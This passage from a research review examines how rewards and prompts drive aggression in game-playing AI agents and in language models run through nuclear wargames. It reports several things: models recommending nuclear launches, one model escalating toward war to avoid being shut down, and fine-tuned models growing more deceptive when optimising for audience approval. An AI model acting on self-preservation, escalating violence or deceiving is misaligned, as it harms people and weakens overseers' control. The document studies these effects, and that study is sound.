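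Finally, the designers lengthened the horizon, which they defined as the time per step divided by 1 − γ, from 60 to 840 seconds. This changes how the agent weighs an immediate reward against the result of the game. Suppose that an early attack earns 1 point at once but lowers the chance of winning the game, which ends ten minutes later, by 30 percentage points. Winners get +5 and losers −5 after the subtraction, so the attack reduces the expected final reward by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points before discounting. Discounting shrinks that loss to about 0.0001 points with a 60-second horizon, so the agent attacks, but only to about 1.5 points with an 840-second horizon, so it holds back. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often.

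### Does the reward discourage killing?

A hero can still gain from killing an enemy hero despite the −0.6 penalty, because a kill also brings gold and experience, and 100 gold or 300 experience points is enough to cancel the penalty. The victim also loses 1 point for dying, which lowers its team's average by 0.2. Because that average is subtracted from the reward of every hero on the killer's team, each of them gains 0.2.

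Take a kill that brings 200 gold and 200 experience points, figures chosen for illustration. Before team spirit and the adjustment for game time, the rewards are:

| | Killer | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | +1.2 | 0 |
| Experience | +0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty for the kill | −0.6 | 0 |
| Victim's death | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **+1.2** | **+0.2** |

OpenAI Five still earned reward for killing, despite a 0.6-point penalty for each kill. Even if a kill brought no gold or experience, the killer's team would gain 5 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.4 points in total. Berner and colleagues explain that they added the penalty to reduce the total reward for a kill, because the gold and experience it brings are worth so much.

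Early in training, the agents favoured large group fights over gathering resources. They either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. At one stage, all five heroes stuck together and fought anyone they met, which earned more in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. Later, they still relied on group fights but avoided them when behind. A longer horizon would explain this change, but the agents were also becoming more skilled, and team spirit was rising.

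In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all the intermediate rewards and set the horizon to one hour. The agents learned much more slowly, but they consistently beat a hand-written program and learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. So agents learn to fight in Dota 2 even when they are rewarded only for winning. Berner and colleagues compared how well the agents played but not how often they fought, so we can't tell how many of OpenAI Five's attacks were due to the intermediate rewards.

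### DipNet

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) rewarded an agent directly for conquest. They first trained DipNet to imitate human players, then trained a copy further through self-play. The copy's reward averaged two scores. The first was +1 for each supply centre gained and −1 for each lost. The second was 34 points for an outright win or, in a draw, a share of 34 points in proportion to the centres held.

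For a power that starts with four centres, the totals before any discounting are as follows (assuming that players own all 34 centres at the end):

| Result | Centres gained or lost | Final result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins with 18 centres | +14 | 34 | 24 |
| Draws with 10 centres | +6 | 10 | 8 |
| Another player wins, 10 centres left | +6 | 0 | 3 |
| Eliminated | −4 | 0 | −2 |

A power cannot gain points overall by trading a centre back and forth, because each loss cancels a gain. But it keeps its points for centres when the game ends, so a power that loses with ten centres still gets 3 points, while the usual scoring rules would give it none.

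Self-play hardly changed DipNet's overall rating, but it changed how DipNet worked with other powers. The share of its support orders that went to another power's units rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those orders that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. So useful support for other powers fell from about 0.75% to 0.48% of all support orders.

Paquette and colleagues link this to earlier findings that agents trained with simple versions of their learning method fail to learn to cooperate. The reward for captures may have contributed, but they didn't train a version without it. Less useful support also doesn't mean more aggression, since players often support one another in attacking a third.

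### Paying for damage in fighting games

Fighting games provide more direct evidence, because researchers have changed the rewards and then measured how the agents fought. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward used in FightLadder, a collection of five such games. Apart from a scaling factor and a bonus at the end, it is

λ × damage dealt − damage taken,

where λ controls how aggressive the agents become. The default is 3 in three of the games and 1 in the other two. If two players each deal and take 10 points of damage, both get 0 at λ = 1, but both gain 20 at λ = 3. The fight is then no longer zero-sum, and both agents earn more by trading blows than by keeping their distance.

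Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents for duels in the game Blade & Soul. All three received 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a defeat, along with rewards for changes in health. They differed in these respects:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
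| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Average length of a match | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins–losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

Matches stop after 180 seconds, so the defensive agent nearly always reached the time limit. The aggressive agent would lose 1,800 × 0.008 = 14.4 points over a full-length match before discounting, more than a win is worth. Match length measures aggression only indirectly, but the differences are large and in the direction the designers intended.

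The aggressive agent also did very well against the professionals, partly because it never gave them the breaks that humans often need. Against another AI agent, it won 59.5% of its matches, slightly fewer than the balanced and defensive agents (63.8% and 63.2%). The style that works best against one opponent can therefore be slightly worse than the alternatives against another.

Other studies found smaller or less successful changes. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), an agent with a defensive reward stayed further from its opponent and used projectiles slightly more often. In *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022), an agent rewarded above all for hitting the opponent won only 12 of its 50 matches against five other agents.

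### Paying for caution in a wargame

Wang and Soatto tried the opposite approach. Their two-player game simplifies Hedgemony, a defence-planning wargame from the research organisation RAND. An attacker and a defender allocate limited resources and move simultaneously over 20 turns. Agents trained on the game's own scoring improved steadily over roughly 50 generations of self-play. Wang and Soatto then tested one reward that penalised bad outcomes more heavily and another that penalised taking actions.

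Both changes led to passive play and more games that ran out of time. A simple example suggests why. If losses count double, an exchange in which each side gains 1 and loses 1 is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to each side, so both prefer a stalemate. Wang and Soatto think the original game already rewarded caution and their additions rewarded it a second time.

However, later generations of these agents never reliably beat earlier ones, which was the students' own condition for comparing behaviour. The passivity may reflect failed learning as much as strategy. The study is weak evidence that such rewards produce restraint, because it was a student project with unstable training runs.

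### Attacking to win or attacking for the reward

An agent may attack because attacking helps it win or because the designer rewarded attacks directly. The two can look identical in ordinary play, since killing an enemy usually earns the reward and also helps the agent win. The difference matters because a designer can remove a bonus for kills much more easily than change what it takes to win.

A good test would train several agents under each of three reward schemes: winning only, winning plus a potential-based reward, and winning plus a plain bonus for kills. Everything else would stay the same. The test would then compare attack rates among equally strong agents, because skill also affects how often attacks succeed. If the agents with the kill bonus attacked more often, the bonus would be the likely reason. None of the studies above made this comparison.

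Researchers could also place the trained agents in positions where chasing kills conflicts with winning. In Dota 2, a wounded enemy hero might be fleeing while the building that decides the game stands undefended. The researchers could play the position out many times after each choice to estimate how much chasing the hero lowers the chance of winning. An agent might chase the hero by mistake, so they would also need to test the agents trained only on winning in the same positions. Those agents would make mistakes too, but they would have no reason to favour kills.

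## Objectives given to language models in words

Researchers who put a language model in a strategy game usually don't train it on that game. They use an already trained model and describe the scoring to it in text, if they describe it at all.

That policy comes from earlier training. The model first learned to predict text from a huge collection. Its developers then trained it to act as an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. How the model plays therefore depends on how its instructions define success and how it has learned to respond to such instructions. It may also misread an objective, ignore it or pursue it further than instructed.

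The debate over which of these matters more goes back to a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues. All five models escalated at some point. They tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. They often justified their actions by deterrence or the advantage of striking first. But every nation in the simulation had goals in its description, so the study couldn't show how the models would have behaved without them.

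### A border crisis with and without a goal

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame that varied this. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. In their game, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations whose long-standing border dispute had become a military crisis. The game had three versions:

| Version | Who set the goals | Result |
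|---|---|---|
| Original crisis | The players | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Red gains new tactical nuclear weapons | The players | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red has to resolve the dispute on its terms | The researchers, for Red | Nuclear weapons used |

The new objective apparently led Red to start a nuclear war, while extra weapons did not. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't name the model or report how often each result occurred. If each game had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear use, all three games in a set of three would still end without it one time in eight.

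Such an objective could favor force over compromise. Suppose Red can either accept a compromise or try to force Blue to give in, which works 30% of the time. A player that sets its own goals might count a compromise as half a success, worth 0.5, and prefer it to force, which is worth 0.3. But if only a settlement on Red's terms counts, the compromise is worth nothing and force is the better choice. The instruction thus gives Red the incentives of a Diplomacy player under winner-take-all scoring, for whom a draw is no better than defeat.

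### Two explanations

League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games comes from the objective rather than the model's disposition. They observe that models with no assigned goal looked for ways out of the crisis, but the same kind of player used nuclear weapons once it had a goal that a compromise couldn't satisfy. If earlier studies built similar pressures into their games, the researchers mistook the effect of those pressures for a tendency of the models.

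They were responding to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which traces escalation to the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie begin with classic works of nuclear strategy by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, which analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames about nuclear decisions also focus on situations in which leaders are considering using nuclear weapons.

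Official statements add to the imbalance. Deterrence requires adversaries to believe a threat, so governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely reach the public record. Relatively little has been written about how to end a nuclear war early, or how to accept defeat instead of starting one. A model trained on this material would learn many arguments for escalating and few for backing down. Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation and acknowledge that nobody knows how much each influence affects models.

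An example from League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames supports the other side. The AI player leading France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. It seems to have repeated history instead of working out what would help it win.

The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What changes | If the objective drives escalation | If training text drives escalation |
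|---|---|---|
| Objective | Models escalate under a coercive goal and much less without one | Models escalate even when nobody gives them a goal |
| Choice of actions | A fixed menu and free-form moves give similar results | Models escalate either way, perhaps more with a menu modelled on the strategy literature |
| Language | A faithful translation makes no difference | Behaviour changes, because each language has its own body of writing |
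| Model | Models that understand the goal behave alike | Models trained on similar text behave alike |

Large differences between models would count against the simple forms of both explanations and suggest that the developers' later training also matters.

Both explanations could be partly true. A model that has to settle a dispute on its own terms must work out how, and it may draw on the strategy literature in its training text. The objective would then trigger the escalation, and the training text would determine how the model escalates.

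### The same goal in different languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the objective fixed and changed the language. Two fictional nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and the model advises Alpha, the only one with nuclear weapons. Alpha's leaders expect to win, which means controlling more of the resource than Beta at the end of the tenth round. The first nine rounds are already fixed, so the model chooses just one level of pressure, from 0 to 10. Level 10 is a nuclear launch, which destroys Beta and wins the game at once. Beta can't go above level 8 and has no way to retaliate.

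Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. Alpha was either behind (10% of the resource against 55%), level (30% each) or ahead (55% against 10%). The models launched in these shares of the English and Japanese runs:

| Model | Behind: English → Japanese | Level: English → Japanese | Ahead: English → Japanese |
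|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 97% | 88% → 97% | 79% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
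| Qwen3-Max | 100% → 93% | 100% → 87% | 100% → 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% → 93% | 83% → 93% | 100% → 87% |

The Claude models launched much less often in Japanese than in English, except for Sonnet when it was behind and in cases where the English rate was too low for a drop to show. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched much less often in Japanese when it was ahead. The other five models launched in most runs in both languages. Other languages had no consistent effect. For example, when Alpha was ahead, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% in English to 0% in French, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 53% to 100%.

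In a further test, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in, with Alpha ahead:

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **English prompt** | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| **Japanese prompt** | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, and a translation error might have made the Japanese version less aggressive. That can't explain the fall in launch rate from 93% to 37%, because both conditions used the English prompt. Telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English had raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, so a small change to the instructions had about as large an effect as the change of language.

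The prompts mentioned neither civilians nor morality, but Sonnet sometimes brought them up. In the 30 English runs with Alpha ahead and no instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral language may have led to restraint, or Sonnet may have written it to fit a decision it was already going to make.

These results are hard to explain by the objective alone, since the goal and the rules were the same in every language. They support the idea that training text matters, but not the specific claim about strategy literature. Touchent proposes that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims. Japanese has a prefix meaning "exposed to the atomic bomb", which people attach to words for pianos, trams and trees that survived. This explanation is a guess, because Touchent couldn't inspect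 the models' training data.

### What the models made of "win"

In the same experiment, models acted differently under the same objective. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when Alpha would otherwise lose and never when Alpha was level or ahead. GPT-5.2 launched every time in all three situations.

When Alpha was ahead, it could guarantee a win without launching. A nation gains more of the resource only if its pressure level is higher than its opponent's. Beta was also limited to level 8, so Alpha could choose level 8 and ensure that Beta gained nothing. Alpha would then have finished with at least 55% against at most 10% for Beta. GPT-5.2 nevertheless said that any non-nuclear move might leave some uncertainty.

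Sonnet's instructions were only to get more of the resource than Beta. In one run, it acknowledged that winning by 45 points and winning by 100 both counted as wins, then added that "the mission is to maximize control". It had turned the win condition into a quantity to maximise, which favoured a launch. A reinforcement learning agent with a fixed reward for winning would have gained nothing from winning with a larger share.

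### Nuclear choices without an instruction to win

Touchent told every model that its leaders expected to win, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done otherwise. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models without such an instruction. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they asked eight models to recommend actions in 76 crisis scenarios on behalf of one of nine nuclear-armed states. The five options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

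Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were in both tests, launched in 83% to 100% of Touchent's English runs. This gap is consistent with the objective driving escalation, but the tests also differ in other ways. Touchent's models played a board game against an opponent that couldn't strike back, and they had only one round left. Any of these could make a launch more attractive.

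Even without a goal, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Such threats are common in the strategy literature and official statements, so their frequency fits Panda and Reddie's account better than the near-absence of nuclear use does.

The country's name made a large difference too. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about each country. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a quarter of the answers for China in a follow-up referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

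In some scenarios, Jensen and colleagues also added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The effect of mentioning a nuclear option and a reason to use it is evidently much smaller than the gap between the two experiments.

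In a small rerun of the benchmark, the researchers let the models reject all the options on the fixed menu and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, which also included arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, they made 40 such proposals. For 28 of these, at least one of two expert reviewers judged the proposal closest to the option that the same model had usually chosen before. Of the remaining 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. So the menu did not seem to push models into choices they would otherwise avoid. But the models were answering single questions, whereas League and Dawson's players invented their own moves over several turns.

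Models often gave different answers to the same question, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is another reason to be cautious about results from a few games.

### More aggressive instructions, same rules

Changing the instructions can make a model more aggressive even when the rules and the win condition stay the same. Duffy and colleagues found that language models playing standard Diplomacy often ordered their units to hold, which wastes turns in a game that players win by capturing territory. They rewrote the instructions three times, first telling models to support their own attacks before those of allies. In the second revision, they argued that nearly every hold was a wasted turn and that even failed attacks forced enemies to defend. In the third, they wrote "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", asked each player to list the centres it would capture, and compared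 its units to conquistadors.

To test each version cheaply, the researchers replayed a single phase of a game many times. The share of hold orders from Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, fell at every step:

| Instructions | Hold orders |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Attack first | 45.8% |
| Take risks | 40.8% |
| Openly offensive | 24.1% |

With the last set of instructions, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. In full games, Devstral-Small, a similar model, played France and captured almost twice as many centres with these instructions as with the original ones. It won nine games out of ten instead of three.

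The number of hold orders is only a rough measure of aggression, because a unit that isn't holding may be moving into an empty province or retreating from a border. The later instructions also contained more examples of valid support orders, so some of the extra wins came from better play. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that models attack readily whenever a game involves war, since Mistral-Small mostly stood still in a game of conquest until someone urged it to attack. Duffy and colleagues suspect that it was passive because its training text included too little writing on Diplomacy strategy.

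Friendly relations may restrain a model as well. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3 with Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, in games with and without negotiation. The rules for winning were the same in both versions, and the score rose with survival, centres held and an early win. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without negotiation, it led by 3.1 points. According to the researchers, good relations with other players had made o3 reluctant to take their territory.

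### Instructions that calm a model down

Instructions can also reduce aggression. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the game by Rivera and colleagues, in which eight nations choose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. They kept the nations' goals, used the scenario without an initial conflict and had a small model, Mistral-7B, play every nation. They tried each change in ten runs:

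| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Think about balancing goals and risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The request to think about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. It reduced violent actions by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear ones. With the original prompt, each nation averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per run, or about six across all nations and all ten runs, so the drop to zero involves few events. The request also comes close to giving the nations another objective. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their original goals.

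Another addition gave the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation, including a warning that adversaries may misread military actions, and lowered the score by only 8%. The result suggests that telling a model what to think about works better than giving it more facts, although a few sentences can't offset an imbalance in its training text.

The effect of temperature, which controls how often a model picks words other than the most likely ones, is harder to fit into either explanation. Lowering it cut escalation almost in half without changing the objective or what the model had learned, so much of the escalation must have come from choices the model made only occasionally. Such choices can add a lot to the score because a single nuclear action counts for 60 points.

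### A dispute over Greenland

More recent models also reacted to how researchers described a dispute. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated American pressure to acquire Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds and chose from eight actions. The researchers counted military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance as escalation. This measures how common hostile actions were, but not whether they became more severe.

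In the English games, 10.7% of actions were escalatory under the basic description. The share rose to 28.6% when Adl and Williams presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and was 10.9% when they instead emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Escalation was therefore no lower with the legal language than under the basic description, and the games with legal language did not include the coercive description. Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset coercive language, but testing this would require giving both to the same players.

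The coercive description didn't explicitly change any player's goal, though a model playing the United States could easily take it as a hint about what to aim for. In another comparison, the researchers told the model playing Russia to act as a spoiler. Escalation fell from 22.2% to 16.1%, although they had expected it to rise. Giving one player a more hostile role can apparently make the group less hostile overall, perhaps because the other players respond by working together.

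Of the 2,572 English games, 317 appear to have been played by a test program instead of the models, since the answers arrived in about two milliseconds. These percentages include those games, and we can't tell whether they make the effect look larger or smaller than it is. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as genuine, so the study doesn't show whether language matters.

### Why models differ

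The eight models in the Greenland game behaved much more alike under the basic description than under the coercive one. On Adl and Williams's combined index of escalation, broken commitments and norm violations, every model scored between 0.05 and 0.09 under the basic description. Under the coercive one, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 0.061 to 0.077, while Kimi K2.6's rose from 0.065 to 0.248.

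The models played the same game and were presumably all trained on the classic strategy texts, so neither the objective nor those texts explain such gaps. Later training is an obvious candidate. Elbaum and Panter point out that GPT-4-Base, the only model without RLHF in the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, escalated the most. This suggests that assistant training can restrain tendencies learned from text. But it evidently doesn't guarantee restraint, since GPT-5.2 had such training and launched in nearly all of Touchent's runs.

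*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models initially chose much as people did and then diverged. They mostly explained their decisions in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. These explanations also fit poorly with the idea that coercive strategy dominates the models' thinking. However, assistant training may have affected how the models justify their choices more than the choices themselves, so the explanations are only weak evidence about what caused the choices.

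Evidence on the newest models is thin. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 3, 2026) presented Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, but the benchmark covers models from earlier generations. The most recent tests are informal ones in the blogger Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and models from the GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi families.

In one scenario, an AI system handles a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident. It can send a diplomatic protest or escalate with sanctions and mobilisation, which raises the risk of war to 10%. All five models chose the protest every time. Fitoussi then added a sentence stating that parliament would permanently shut down the system if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other models still chose the protest in all but two of Kimi's 120 runs. Nobody had told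 the models to value their own survival, so the added sentence created an incentive to escalate almost only for Grok.

In another scenario, Sonnet 5.5 could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and in none of 12 when it led China against the United States. It never gave nationality as a reason. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, so even two models from one developer can respond differently to the same text.

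Fitoussi also wrote a scored game in which launching a nuclear strike earned more points whatever the other side did, although both sides did far worse if both launched. Mistral's model launched even against a calm opponent that had made no threats. Because launching earned more points, the result could reflect the scoring, the model's disposition or both. Running the same game with points that favoured restraint would help to distinguish these explanations.

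### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence supports a weaker version of each explanation. Instructions can greatly change how aggressively a model plays under the same rules, which must be true if League and Dawson's account is right. But their central claim, that models look for peaceful solutions until someone gives them a coercive goal, is based on a handful of games. Comparing Welfare Diplomacy with the standard game doesn't settle the question, because the two versions differed in their rules as well as their stated goals. Payne's crisis games varied the deadlines and scenario texts but never removed the pressure to win.

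Panda and Reddie are probably right that training text matters, given the effects of language and country names. There is much less evidence that the strategy classics in particular make models escalate. Mistral-Small's passivity in Diplomacy and the rarity of nuclear use in the benchmark are evidence against a general tendency to escalate.

League and Dawson propose an experiment in which players would either set their own goals or receive one, and either choose their moves from a menu or describe them freely. It would test all four combinations using the same scenario and the exact same version of the model. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs.

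Their design would separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu, but it wouldn't test the role of training text, because a single model in one language has a single training history. Adding the language of reasoning would help. So would a peaceful goal, since merely having a goal might make a model more active. The conditions would be:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Goal | None; resolve the dispute on its terms; resolve the dispute without war |
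| Actions | Menu; free-form |
| Reasoning language | English; Japanese |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. At 30 games per combination, each model would play 360 games. Each goal would appear in 120 of them, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about 9 percentage points. Reviewers who didn't know the players' goals would have to rate the free-form moves on the same scale as the menu moves.

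If the coercive goal raised escalation by a similar amount in both languages, and models rarely escalated without it, that would strongly support League and Dawson's explanation. Frequent escalation without any goal would favour Panda and Reddie's. If the coercive goal led to nuclear use when a model reasoned in English but not in Japanese, nuclear use would depend on both the objective and the training text. Repeating the experiment with several models would show how much the results depend on the developer.

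Researchers could test the training-text explanation more directly by changing the text. They could take two copies of an open model, train one further on writing about coercion and the other on writing about de-escalation, and have both play the same crisis with the same goals. They could also compare a model before and after its training as an assistant to see whether that training changes how it responds to a coercive goal.

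## Whether aggression learned under one rule persists under another

An agent may attack because attacking raises its score under the current rules, or because attacking raised its score during training and it kept the habit. If the current rules are the cause, changing the scoring so that attacks no longer help should stop them. A habit would persist after the change until further training removed it.

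Aggression almost always persists in a reinforcement learning agent whose training has stopped. The Pong agents' only input was the screen, which doesn't show the reward, so a competitive agent that had stopped training would keep serving quickly after a switch to cooperative rewards. A language model may adapt at once if its instructions include the new rule.

### A test for carry-over

The basic test is to train an agent under rule A, let it play under rule B and compare it with an agent trained under B. An untrained copy should play under B as well. Suppose that A scores players by their margin over a rival and B by their own points. With invented numbers, the results might be:

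| Agent | Attack rate under rule B |
|---|---|
| Trained under A | 35% |
| Trained under B | 10% |
| Trained under neither | 30% |

If the first agent attacked 60% of the time under A, it has clearly adapted to B. It still attacks 25 percentage points more often than the agent trained under B, but only 5 of those points come from its training under A. The untrained copy accounts for the other 20. All three agents need the same instructions and opponents, since a new partner can change behaviour as much as a new rule. (Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar players change the partners and leave the rule alone.)

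No published study appears to have run this whole test with attacks as the measure. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design. They fine-tuned 49 language models of at most 3 billion parameters on each of 15 simple games, then had every resulting model play all 15. The training taught equilibrium moves, and they measured how much closer it brought each model to equilibrium in the other games. The pairing of training game and test game explained 77.1% of the variation in that measure, while the choice of model explained only 2.8%.

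Two features helped predict training's effect on games left out of the analysis: how much the equilibrium relies on random choice, and whether a player's best move depends on the opponent's. On both features, the prisoner's dilemma matches Harmony, a game in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. A model that had learned to defect would do badly in Harmony, but one that had learned to choose the move that always scores higher would cooperate. So training on a selfish equilibrium doesn't have to produce a selfish model. The prompts also left out the games' names and used random letters for the actions, which made it hard for a model to learn "defect" as a habit.

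### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested whether cooperation learned in one game carries over to others. They trained versions of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each version received either its own payoff, a penalty for breaking a moral norm, a reward based on both players' payoffs, or a mixture of selfish and moral reward. The trained models then played four other games with simple payoff tables.

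Some of the moral strategies carried over. However, the model trained on collective reward cooperated even where that was the wrong move, which suggests that it had learned to cooperate more than to work out which action was best. Swapping the words for the two actions also changed its behaviour, so part of what it had learned depended on the labels. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this through further training with a moral reward.

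*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the moral strategies generalise. The objection seems fair, since a model could do well in all of these games by treating them as versions of the training game. Players also cannot attack or remove one another in these games, so the results concern cooperation in payoff tables and are only weak evidence of what would happen to learned aggression.

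### Training to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on tasks that look more like real work. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a simulated audience of 20 personas, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, they also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

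After this second version, Qwen beat its untrained self in 50.5% of comparisons in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content and flagged these shares before and after training:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
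| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The changes in sales are smaller still. Qwen misrepresented about 13 of 1,024 test products, up from about 9, and hardly sold more as a result. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so competition for attention doesn't always favour falsehood.

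El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but always on the task each model had trained for. Their results show what models learn from competing for an audience, but not whether the dishonesty would persist if the same model had to write a neutral product description with no rival. Deception is not in itself aggression, although a false claim that takes a customer from a competitor comes close.

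Research on emergent misalignment gives some idea of how far such habits might spread. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in other areas too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this for GPT-4o after training on bad advice in various fields, including car maintenance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the further a test question was from the training examples in the original model's representations, the less harmful the answer tended to be (an average rank correlation of −0.73 in 12 experiments).

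If competitive training works the same way, a model that has learned to oversell electronics would mislead people more about kitchen appliances than about medicine. The habit might also be easy to remove. In the *Persona Features* experiments, 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But the comparison is loose, because those models had learned from deliberately bad examples, whereas El and Zou selected messages only for their popularity.

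### Self-play on games of winning and losing

Developers increasingly use competitive games to improve language models' general abilities, so side effects on behaviour are a practical concern. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its win rate against a Gemini model in Truth and Deception, a game it hadn't trained on, rose from 49.6% to 84.0%.

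These results show that skills carried over, but the researchers didn't measure whether the models became less cooperative or more hostile. *MARSHAL* (2025) describes self-play on both cooperative and competitive games and reports better performance when several models work together, but it doesn't measure these changes either. A model that wins more often at a game of deception may have become better at lying, at spotting lies or at following the rules.

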